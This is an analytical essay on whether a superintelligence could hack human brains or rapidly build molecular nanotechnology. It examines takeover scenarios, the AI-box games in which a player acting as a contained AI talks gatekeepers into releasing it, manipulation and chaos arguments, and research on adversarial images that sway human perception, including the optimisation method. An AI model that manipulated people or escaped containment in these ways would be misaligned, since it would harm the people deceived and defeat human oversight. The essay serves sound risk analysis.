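# Could a superintelligence hack human brains or build nanotechnology quickly? The claims and how to assess them

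## The two claims and the premises behind them

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including science and social reasoning. The system is hypothetical, and some researchers argue that if anyone builds one whose goals conflict with human survival, it could kill everyone. To make the danger concrete they often point to two things such a system might do. It might take control of people through what they see, hear or read, much as an intruder takes control of a computer. It might also develop molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions, and do so within days or months from ordinary laboratory supplies. (The word "nanotechnology" more often refers to the study of very small materials, an established field that nobody in this debate disputes.)

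The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Over the years, they have changed how they word the claims and what conditions they attach.

### How the claims took shape

Yudkowsky set out the nanotechnology claim in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. In his scenario, an AI learns to design proteins, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories, gets someone to mix them, and uses the crude machinery that forms to build better machinery. He put the time required at "imaginably, on the order of a week", counted from when the AI can first solve the protein folding problem. The human helper is "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story", so the AI needs no more power over a mind than a competent swindler already has.

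*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the "superpowers" he thought most useful to an AI trying to take control. They include social manipulation, hacking and technology research. Hacking here meant using computers to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, or to escape human control. Social manipulation was listed separately and meant winning support and steering what people do.

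By 2021 people also spoke of hacking human minds. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares responded to a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the challenge of building lethal nanomachines is "very likely bottlenecked on cognition alone". Carlsmith asked what else he had in mind besides nanotechnology. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, summarised the answer as being that unlimited hacking ability, nanotechnology, biotechnology, "directly hacking human minds" and unknown tricks of physics would easily suffice. The phrase about hacking minds is Bensinger's paraphrase, and he did not explain how it would work.

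Yudkowsky paired the two ideas in June 2022, in a numbered list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal. His second point is that a sufficiently powerful mind with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would not find it difficult to "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Bootstrapping means using crude tools to build better ones, which build better ones again, and he says his usual example is nanotechnology. His third point concerns the level of ability at which the builders of a badly designed AI get no second try. He writes that an AI reaches that level if it can design a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to assemble the ingredients. Alternatively, it reaches that level if it is "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them.

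Yudkowsky developed the comparison with computer security in a dialogue that he drafted in 2024 for a book with Soares and later released as discarded material. One character insists that he can always refuse to be persuaded. The other replies that he has misjudged the kind of attack, and should picture "a computer security expert, seeing your brain as a system made of parts". The attacker can only talk, but Yudkowsky also gives it a detailed model of what each of the listener's brain areas is doing, and a better understanding of human thought than people have ever had.

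*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in 2025 with a long online supplement. In the supplement's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their "best guess" is that advanced nanotechnology is "within the range of things an artificial superintelligence could figure out", because the task looks to them mostly like a matter of thinking and they do not expect testing to take very long. They concede that early smarter-than-human systems might not manage it, and they say the book's argument does not depend on the guess. The book's ninth chapter ends a fictional story of AI takeover with technology close to the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe the particular devices as speculative and the closeness to physical limits as "an easier call".

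### What the claims assert, and how confidently

Stripped of their settings, the claims come to this:

- **Brain hacking:** a superintelligence that can communicate with a person could get that person to do or believe what it chooses, whatever the person's own judgement would have been.
- **Rapid nanotechnology:** a superintelligence that starts from existing knowledge, and from equipment and services already on sale, could develop molecular nanotechnology within days or months.

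The strength of each claim depends on what the system starts with and what it has to achieve. Hacking a person's brain is far easier if the system has a complete wiring diagram of that brain, controls everything the person sees and hears through a headset, and can work undisturbed for as long as it likes than if it can only type messages to a stranger who may close the window. It also matters whether the target is one susceptible person or anyone at all, and whether the goal is a single act or lasting obedience. For nanotechnology, it matters how well equipped the laboratory is, how many experiments the system may run, and what counts as success. Building one crude device that works is a much smaller achievement than building a molecular factory, a system of molecular machines that can follow instructions to build many products, including copies of itself.

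Carlsmith gave a useful, strong version of the claim in his replies to Soares, in which there is "a single system that can nano-tech all humans very easily", starting from knowledge and technology not especially different from today's. A person could accept that some superintelligence will one day build nanotechnology and still reject this version, because superintelligence is defined by comparison with the best individual humans. A system could meet that definition and still invent more slowly than the world's scientists do together.

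Neither man put a number on either claim. Soares did give probabilities for three other propositions: 85 per cent that capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible and affordable by 2070, 95 per cent that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, and 95 per cent that the unsafe ones, once in use, disempower humanity. These multiply to about 77 per cent, while Carlsmith's figure for all three together was about 5 per cent. Carlsmith seems to have suspected that Soares was including nanotechnology in the 85 per cent, since he said he was open to betting if it covered the demanding version above. The proponents express their confidence in the two claims themselves with words such as "very likely", "best guess" and "probably", which are hard to score.

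### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence would kill everyone. The phrase describes what the scenario is for, which critics and proponents often understand differently. Someone making a lower-bound argument tries to show that a superintelligence could do at least one specific thing, and that doing it would be enough to defeat humanity. If both claims hold, the superintelligence has a sufficient method available, even if it ends up using a different one.

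A superintelligence probably wouldn't bother with proteins in a beaker, and Yudkowsky agrees that it might find something better. A relevant objection to his example is that the method would fail or would take decades. In response, proponents can appeal to other examples, or to methods nobody has thought of yet. But they are then relying on a general expectation about intelligence instead of a specific engineering claim, and that expectation needs its own support.

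One way to set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is to look at what people have already done. In the 2024 dialogue, Yudkowsky describes security researchers who recovered a 378-bit secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. He reasons that a superintelligence could do at least as much. Similarly, he argues that tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves can exist because algae already are such factories.

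The other source is calculation from cautious assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares take as their model a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He assumed that each bit of information would take a hundred atoms to store, and calculated that the contents of every book ever written would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. Feynman knew a hundred atoms would be enough because DNA uses about fifty per bit.

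The speaker trick shows the least that a superintelligence could do to a phone. Extending that conclusion to brains depends on an analogy between brains and phones. Similarly, algae show that one kind of self-copying factory exists, but it takes further argument to show that a factory could build whatever its designer wants.

### Four premises

Each claim holds only if four things are true. Physics must allow the feat (possibility). The system must be able to work out how to do it from the knowledge available to it (discovery). It must be able to carry out the plan through the channels it has (access). And it must finish before people can respond (speed). *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, also separates the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics from the objection that a decisive technology would take a long time to develop.

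| Premise | Brain hacking | Rapid nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some message, image or sound would make this person do or believe the chosen thing | Machines that build by placing atoms or molecules can exist and work |
| Discovery | The system can find that input from what it knows about people and about this person | The system can work out a design, and a route to it from present-day tools |
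| Access | It can reach the person for long enough, and see enough of the reaction | It can get materials, laboratory work and someone to do the handling |
| Speed | It succeeds before the person breaks off or others step in | A working molecular factory exists before anyone notices and stops the project |

Proponents accept that some feats are impossible even for a superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for superintelligence says it could not cross astronomical distances much faster than light.

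Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about discovery. Soares argued that completing 90 per cent of the reasoning about how nanomachines will behave does not yield machines with 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith doubted that the technology would arrive so abruptly, and pointed to aeroplanes, which at first flew only short distances and then improved. Their disagreement also matters for speed, because if half-understood nanotechnology produces half-working devices, other people have a chance to see them.

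The two claims are connected because the AI would need a person to mix the vials, and a system that could hack brains could easily recruit one. The proponents don't rely on this connection, however. Soares notes that an AI with an internet connection could obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks without meeting them, so on his account it could simply pay a stranger to mix the vials.

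### Why "not ruled out by physics" settles so little

Arguments about both claims often stop at the observation that no law of nature forbids them. This is weaker than it sounds, even for the possibility premise, because failing to find a prohibition doesn't show that something would work. A worked calculation or an existing example is better evidence. Even if possibility is granted in full, the other three premises are still open.

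Yudkowsky and Soares give the good example of a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond, which is easy to describe and hard to make. Knowing that physics permits the finished object doesn't show an engineer how to make it with the tools available. Feynman's speck of dust is an example of the same problem over a longer period. His calculation was sound in 1959, yet by the supplement's figures a two-terabyte memory card, which is far bigger than a speck, holds about one fifty-seventh as much information as he described.

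The distinction between what is possible and what can be discovered also applies to brains. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue accepts, for the sake of argument, that some sequence of words might make a particular person hand over a password, but doubts that even a superintelligence could find those words by reading the person's social media profile. These two views are consistent.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an engineer needs only one successful route, however many others fail. Where physics is known to permit a concrete feat, they write, history suggests that there is often some way to achieve it. That may well be right, but it doesn't show how long the feat would take. Somebody who argued in 1650 that flying machines were possible would have been correct, but would have had no reason to expect one by 1660. To conclude that a superintelligence could succeed within months, proponents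 also need their two further judgements, that the problem is mostly one of thought and that testing will be short.

It would be a mistake, though, to guess a probability for each premise and multiply the guesses as if they were unrelated. Soares made this complaint about Carlsmith's report: anyone who splits an argument into *n* steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Four premises at one half each give 1/16, or about 6 per cent. The correct calculation asks how likely each premise is given the ones before it:

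P(all four) = P(possibility) × P(discovery | possibility) × P(access | possibility, discovery) × P(speed | possibility, discovery, access)

If someone gives possibility a probability of 0.5, and each of the three later premises 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36 per cent. Carlsmith answered that some arguments do depend on several separate conditions, and that the skill lies in telling which ones do. In this argument, some premises probably depend on each other more than others do. A system that understood molecules well enough to design the machines would presumably need fewer experiments to get them working, so the probabilities of discovery and speed should rise and fall together. Access depends more on what laboratories will sell and to whom, and on who is watching the system, and a better theory of molecules doesn't directly change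 any of these.

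## What "hacking a human brain" means and why it might be possible

People use "hacking a human brain" to mean at least four different things. Each would require different knowledge and a different way of reaching the target.

### Four kinds of attack

The mildest possibility is persuasion better than any human's. The attacker would use arguments, promises, threats and lies, as people do, and the listener could still weigh them. The attacker would need a good general understanding of what people want and fear, but could communicate by typed text alone. This would become brain hacking if the attacker could reliably bring a person to any conclusion it chose. Most persuasion doesn't qualify, since someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has used her own judgement. Researchers have measured how far current AI systems shift people's opinions, but an average shift across many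 people is a much weaker effect than reliably bringing one person to any chosen conclusion.

An AI might not need that much control to be dangerous. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay posted online, suggests that an AI could help a number of ambitious people try to take over a country and drop those who made no progress. Lenin and Hitler gained that sort of power without help from a superintelligence. Under this plan, the AI would only have to find willing people and would not need to control any particular person.

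A second kind of attack is prolonged manipulation tailored to one person. The attacker needs to know that person's history, habits and weak points, and needs repeated private contact, probably over weeks or months, to learn them and build trust. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, describes an early case in which nobody intended any manipulation. Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language, and over many conversations he became convinced that it was sentient. The paper also discusses Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose designers tuned it to keep conversations going. Its users averaged 23 exchanges a session, compared with nine when people text each other. More recently, The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* described an elderly man in New Jersey who packed his bags to visit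 a chatbot called Big Sis Billie in New York. He fell while rushing for the train, and died. These cases show that chatbots can have large effects on some people, but producing a chosen effect on a chosen person would require much more control.

The third kind is a sensory exploit, meaning an image, sound or other input that changes brain activity or behaviour without giving the person a reason. The attacker needs a detailed understanding of human perception and fine control over a screen or speaker, which a text window doesn't provide. The common picture of such an attack comes from fiction. In David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), certain images kill people who look at them, roughly as a malformed file can crash a program. Perception experiments have found far milder effects.

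Finally, the attacker might work from a detailed model or scan of one particular brain. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from the research group AI Impacts, describes a method in which the attacker simulates the person, tries many messages on the simulation, and sends the real person whichever one worked best. The message could be plain text. Getting the model is the hard part, because the attacker would have to measure the brain's wiring and its current activity, and no existing scanner can do that for a living person. By 2023 nobody had simulated even the roundworm *C. elegans* well enough to reproduce its behavior, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists have known how they connect since 1986. AI Impacts thinks a lack of funding is part of the explanation.

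These four kinds of attack are easy to confuse. Con artists and cult leaders are good evidence that the first two sometimes work, but little evidence about the other two. The attacker in Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue uses the channel of the first kind and has the knowledge of the fourth, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how it got its model of the listener's brain. If it had to infer everything about the listener from the conversation, it would have a very good model of people in general but only some guesses about this listener.

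### The argument from computer security

Yudkowsky doesn't set out his comparison with computer security as a list of premises, but it comes to something like this:

1. A brain is a physical system, and what it does depends on what goes into it.
2. Evolution never hardened brains against an attacker of this kind.
3. Complex systems that nobody has hardened contain flaws that an attacker can exploit.
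4. A superintelligence would find flaws of this sort in a brain and be able to use them.

Few people in this debate would deny the first premise, but it doesn't establish that an attacker could make a person do what it chooses. Let *f*(*s*, *x*) be what a person does when her brain is in state *s* and she receives the input *x*. If brains are physical systems, some such relation exists, perhaps with a random element. To get her to perform a chosen act *b*, the attacker needs an input that its channel can carry and for which *f*(*s*, *x*) = *b*. A brain's being physical doesn't guarantee that such an input exists, just as a pocket calculator is physical but no sequence of key presses will make it play a tune.

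Even if a suitable input exists, the attacker has to find it without knowing *s*. It needs either an input that works for most of the brain states consistent with what it has observed, or a plan for choosing each message based on the last reply. Most of the disagreement about brain hacking seems to be about whether an attacker could find such an input or plan, rather than whether one exists.

The second premise is about half right, and it is more convincing for sensory exploits than for persuasion. Humans have always had to deal with liars, flatterers and rivals, and anyone who believed everything would presumably have left fewer descendants, so people should have evolved some resistance to persuasion. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that evolution selected for skill at persuasion much more strongly than for skill at mathematics, and that superhuman persuasion will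 therefore probably arrive later than superhuman mathematics. But our ancestors never met a speaker who could do the equivalent of a week's thinking between sentences, or saw an image computed pixel by pixel to affect the viewer.

Yudkowsky would reply that brains fail even the simplest security conditions, such as never accepting an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow. He says that nobody can imagine a human mind meeting a condition like that, and he's surely right. But even if a person accepts many bad arguments, there may be conclusions an attacker wants that no argument would persuade them to accept.

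The third premise has held up very well for computers. One of Yudkowsky's examples is Rowhammer, a class of attacks in which a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighboring cells. A programmer might have a valid mathematical proof that a piece of software never writes to a certain part of memory, but the attack works anyway because the proof assumed that the memory chips would behave normally. People who say they can't see how a brain could have a weakness of this kind are in much the same position as that programmer.

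But computers are unusually easy to take over once an attacker finds a flaw. A processor carries out any valid instruction that reaches it, and a single changed bit can turn an ordinary user into an administrator. Brains have plenty of flaws, including optical illusions and predictable errors of reasoning, but nobody has found anything resembling an administrator account in them. Many software flaws only crash the program, which is what Langford's images do to a brain. Making someone carry out a chosen action requires a much more specific flaw.

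Some of the most impressive attacks on computers steal information without taking control. The speaker-light attack only recovered a phone's secret key, and the phone had to keep using that key for about an hour. The closest human equivalent would be working out what people are thinking from their faces and hesitations. A superintelligence might well be extraordinarily good at this, and it would help with manipulation, but it would not by itself amount to controlling people.

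### Would a superintelligence find the flaws?

A security researcher can usually practice on a copy of the target. Installations of the same operating system are nearly identical, so the researcher can crash and restart a private copy repeatedly, then use the finished attack on somebody else's machine. Brains differ from one another, keep changing, and can't be restarted. A clumsy first attempt also leaves the person warier.

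The nearest substitute for a copy is a large population. In a newspaper piece republished by VUB, a university in Brussels, professor Vincent Ginis describes today's persuasion methods as brute-force attacks that their users discovered by trial and error on whole populations, without much understanding of how people think. He says industries worth hundreds of billions already depend on these methods, and he expects AI systems to get better at predicting whom a message will work on, when and why. An attacker could learn a lot about types of people this way, but less about how to make a particular person do something she is determined not to do, because few people in its data will have been in her position.

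Noise is a smaller obstacle. If the same words sometimes work on a person and sometimes don't, the attacker can try again. If each approach has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent approaches succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The approaches wouldn't be independent, since people who notice one attempt tend to watch for the next, so the figure for a suspicious target would be lower. That hardly matters to an attacker who has thousands of possible targets and needs only one of them to give way.

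The narrowness of a text channel also matters, mostly because it limits what the attacker can learn about its target. At 250 words a minute, and very roughly ten bits of information a word, a reader takes in about 300,000 bits in two hours, which is enough for a vast number of different conversations. Someone who typed without a pause at 40 words a minute would send back about 50,000 bits in the same time, whereas a human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. The attacker would have to infer nearly everything else about the target from its general knowledge of people. Video, audio, or ten years of the target's private messages would help it a great deal.

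Text is also limited because it affects readers mainly through their understanding of it. An attack through a text window would therefore look more like persuasion or manipulation than a sensory exploit, however clever the attacker is.

### The chaos objection

Some critics think chaos puts a more basic limit on what any attacker could know about a brain. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially, so that after a while a forecast is no better than a guess. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that parts of the brain are chaotic and that no amount of intelligence can get around this. They say that if even a superintelligence can't predict how someone will respond, it will find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over that person.

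Jeffrey Heninger (2023) explains the idea with pinball, calculating that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one of a couple of centimetres, about the width of a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

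The same arithmetic applies to brains, with time in place of bounces. If the uncertainty doubles every τ seconds, an initial error δ₀ becomes

δ(*t*) = δ₀ × 2^(*t*/τ)

*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that small errors in predicting the brain's electrical activity double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during an epileptic seizure. For a group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, they double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. A measurement accurate to one part in a million allows for about twenty doublings, so it would be useless for prediction after 6 to 10 seconds in the first case and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in the second. AI Impacts estimates that a simulated copy of a brain could predict the original for at most about one second. That seems too definite, since the limit depends on the copy's initial accuracy, but a limit of ten seconds would be little better for an attacker who wanted to rehearse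 a two-hour conversation on a simulation.

Researchers don't know how much of a healthy brain is chaotic. The best evidence of chaos comes from single cells, as Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* also reports, and a standard example is a giant nerve fibre from a squid. For the whole brain, researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings show chaos or just noise. AI Impacts concludes that both chaotic and orderly behaviour occur at every scale, and accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. It gives the example of rabbits, in which activity in the brain area that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the animal meets a smell it has learned. This example seems to help the attacker, because it shows that the right input can sometimes make a brain more predictable.

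Critics of the objection mostly reply that an attacker doesn't need long forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that people carry out plans in a world full of chaotic systems, so an argument from chaos that ruled out a superintelligence's plans would seem to rule out ours too. It adds that outside control can make a chaotic system predictable, as when rapid vibration holds a double pendulum upright. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader observed that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can still control it instead of predicting the whole game.

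Steering with feedback works because each new observation resets the error. If the attacker observes and corrects every Δ*t* seconds, the uncertainty stays below about δ₀ × 2^(Δ*t*/τ) however long the conversation lasts, where δ₀ is the uncertainty just after an observation and τ is the time it takes to double. A speaker who watches the listener's reactions therefore needs to predict only the next reply, not the whole conversation.

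AI Impacts anticipated part of this. It argues that the attacker's corrections must come faster than the errors grow and must be of the same kind as the disturbances. If chaos in the brain magnifies the random motion of molecules until it affects behaviour, the attacker would have to make corrections at the scale of atoms, inside the skull. If the small disturbances average out at some level in between, most of the important uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which an outsider may be able to control.

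This rules out controlling somebody's neurons moment by moment through conversation, since people take several seconds to exchange remarks and neurons can diverge in milliseconds. But an attacker who wants a password cares about whether the person feels friendly, worried or rushed. These states last for minutes and are easy enough to read that ordinary salespeople do it. The chaos objection is therefore strong against an attacker who plans everything in advance on a simulated brain, and against stories in which an AI says one odd sentence that sets off a long chain of events ending in its victory. It is weak against persuasion and long manipulation. Sensory exploits probably fall in between, because an effect that takes a fraction of a second leaves little time for errors to grow.

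Another reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that an attacker that relies on feedback to correct its approach has to stay in contact with its target. A weakly superhuman manipulator might therefore lose its hold on someone who went on a nature retreat.

### Refusing and walking away

In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to test a common response to these claims, that people could just say no. In each of two games, he played an AI shut inside a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and would receive $10 in the first game or $20 in the second for keeping the AI inside until the end. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or win by a trick of wording. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won the first, lost the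 other two, and then stopped.

The results are interesting but weak as evidence, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal". The rules forbid either player to reveal what happened without the other's consent, and he hasn't published the transcripts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on a real guard or to something that makes sense only in a game. He chose the first players because they said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which makes their defeat more striking, but they were volunteers with an interest in the subject and very little to lose. The gatekeeper who lost the third game has said that he didn't care about the stakes and wanted to see the methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with an outside reason to win. Even if the five players had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible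 with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Other people have played the game with mixed results. A player who goes by Tuxedage won once and then accepted two more challenges from the highest bidders. He lost both, according to his *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. At most, the games show that even a human can persuade some people who feel certain they would refuse.

The rules also take away the gatekeeper's best defences. Gatekeepers can't stop talking before the time is up, and they can't consult friends. If they say they want a week to think, the other player can announce that the week has passed. A reader of *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a lost game, remarked that with a real AI he would think about most proposals overnight and ask other sensible people about them. Those precautions would defeat many human swindlers, who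 depend on hurrying their victims.

Walking away or consulting a friend might work less well against a superintelligence that people already use for everything. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* includes the reply that such a system could also influence the target's allies and most of the information they all see, and that people may not be able to avoid AI even if they try. The friend may have asked the same system. This is a serious answer to the idea that anyone can walk away, but it changes the claim from one about a conversation to one about a campaign against many people. Influencing a person's friends and news sources as well takes longer and gives more people a chance to notice.

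## Images and sounds that act on the brain without persuasion

At least one sensory exploit already exists, and it can put people in hospital. In December 1997, a Pokémon episode on Japanese television included a few seconds of flashing coloured light, and 685 children had seizures, according to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*. Most of the hospital cases had no warning that they were vulnerable, since 76 per cent had never had a seizure before, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*.

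*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives the often-cited estimate that 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, so an audience of a million would include about 250 people with the condition. Between 0.3 and 8 per cent of people may show an abnormal brain response to flashing light, though not all of them have photosensitive epilepsy. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) notes that photosensitivity peaks between the ages of 7 and 19, which probably helps to explain why a children's programme did so much harm.

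The broadcast shows that an image can affect people without going through their judgement. But the effect was a seizure, and nobody could have used it to make a child do something specific, such as hand over a key. *Reflex Epilepsy*, a review of seizures with outside triggers, describes the nearest thing to steered behaviour. About a tenth of patients with television-induced seizures feel a compulsive attraction to the screen before the convulsion, but nobody can redirect that attraction to anything else. The effect also proved fairly easy to block once people knew about it. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that television-related seizures in Japan fell after broadcasters adopted limits on flashing images.

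Illusions affect far more people and do them no harm. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. People who measure the lines still see them as unequal, but they believe the measurement and would bet on it. Similarly, when a video shows a speaker mouthing one syllable while the soundtrack plays another, many people hear a third.

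The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to face first one way and then the other, comes a little closer to control. A slight change to the drawing can favour one of the two directions, as *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* explains, although the viewer's mood, experience and alertness also matter. Whoever draws the cube can influence what the viewer sees, but only by favouring a direction that the drawing already allows.

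### How adversarial examples work

People found these effects by accident or by trial and error. Computer scientists have since developed a way to search for misleading images automatically, although they designed it to mislead machines. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model misclassify it.

An image classifier turns the numbers that make up a picture into a probability for each category, such as "cat" or "dog". The model's gradient gives the effect that a small increase in each of those numbers would have on the probability of a chosen category. An attacker moves every number a little in the helpful direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. In the standard method, which Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe, the attacker looks for the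 altered image *x*′ that minimises

L(*x*′) = −log P(target | *x*′), subject to |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here *x* is the original image, *x*ᵢ is one of its numbers, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows, usually a few steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Each round of the search is

*x*′ ← clip(*x*′ − η∇L(*x*′))

where ∇L is the gradient, η sets the size of the step, and "clip" brings back any number that has moved by more than ε.

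A toy classifier shows why tiny changes can add up. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.0001 or −0.0001, adds the results to get a score *s*, and gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a photograph of a dog scores −5, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 per cent. Raising every number that has a positive weight by 2, and lowering every number that has a negative weight by 2, increases the score by 150,528 × 0.0001 × 2, or about 30, and the probability of "cat" rises to almost 100 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.08.

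Images that fool one classifier often fool others, even ones with a very different design, so an attacker can sometimes mislead a system without access to it. Researchers therefore wondered whether images built to fool several classifiers would also fool people, even though nobody can calculate gradients for a human brain.

### What they do to people

Images altered to fool image classifiers can also slightly mislead people who see them briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made images that fooled ten classifiers at once, after adding a stage to the classifiers that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight volunteers saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by patterns of visual noise, and then chose between two categories. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on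 a 255-step scale, which is enough to notice.

Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate with altered pictures than with clean ones. Any distortion might have had that effect, so the researchers also tried turning the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which distorted the pictures as much but no longer targeted the wrong answer. A smaller majority, 22 of the 35, did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down, though the difference across all trials was still very unlikely to be chance. A better test used pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with changes of up to 40 steps. People chose the intended answer significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

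The images generally didn't fool people who could look without a time limit. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People with time to look might be more robust because the brain checks its first impression using connections that these classifiers lack. Alternatively, they might remain highly vulnerable to images that nobody can yet design, because the classifiers are too unlike a brain that has time to work. A superintelligence would benefit only if the second explanation is right, because it could then use a better model of human vision to find better attacks.

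Veerabadran's team, which included many of the same researchers, found that a small effect remains even when people can look at the pictures for as long as they like. In each of three online experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the predicted picture on 52 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaged over the four sizes of change, the human bias in this experiment was between 5 and 7 percentage points.

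These questions had no right answer, so even a very slight bias could decide people's choices. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single altered picture showed, people made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. A bias of 2 percentage points is also hard to detect in one person, let alone exploit, because it takes about 2,400 choices to distinguish 52 per cent from 50 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. The researchers point out that it might still be useful to an attacker who could alter pictures for millions of people.

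Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, is more pessimistic. In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he said that targeted manipulation is one of his largest fears about AI, and that he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for his particular brain. He may be right, but such material would work largely through its meaning and through what the system had learned about him, and the cat experiments didn't test either of these.

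People have read too much into such experiments before. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess how a machine would label strange pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak, seemed to come from educated guesses about features such as colour, and fell to near chance when they controlled for the design of the experiment. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the later work of Veerabadran and colleagues. Their participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on which category the question named, which a general preference for one picture can't explain.

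### Larger changes and better models

Larger changes have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures of animals using "robust" classifiers, which are artificial neural networks (ANNs) trained to resist adversarial examples. Robust classifiers resemble primate vision more closely than ordinary ones do. Online volunteers saw the altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories. About 90 per cent of their answers did not name the original animal. In a separate test, the researchers picked a target animal, and 60 per cent of answers named it, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary classifier had very little effect.

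The study limited the total change to a picture, which works out at about 20 steps out of 255 for a typical pixel value. Random changes of that size don't affect what people see. The viewers may not have been making a mistake, though, because the alterations build features of the target animal into the picture. Someone who notices a bit of crab in a photograph of a dog and answers "crab" is partly right. With this method, one graphics chip can produce a hundred altered pictures in under five minutes.

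Researchers have since tried to fit the models to individuals. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) created ambiguous pictures that people classify differently, then used models of particular people to steer those people's answers. Training on a group's responses improved the model's predictions by about 4 per cent. Further training on one person's responses improved them by about 2 per cent, a small gain from personal data, at least for classifying pictures.

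The latest results also suggest that robust classifiers are poorer substitutes for people than they had seemed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85 to 87 per cent of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time.

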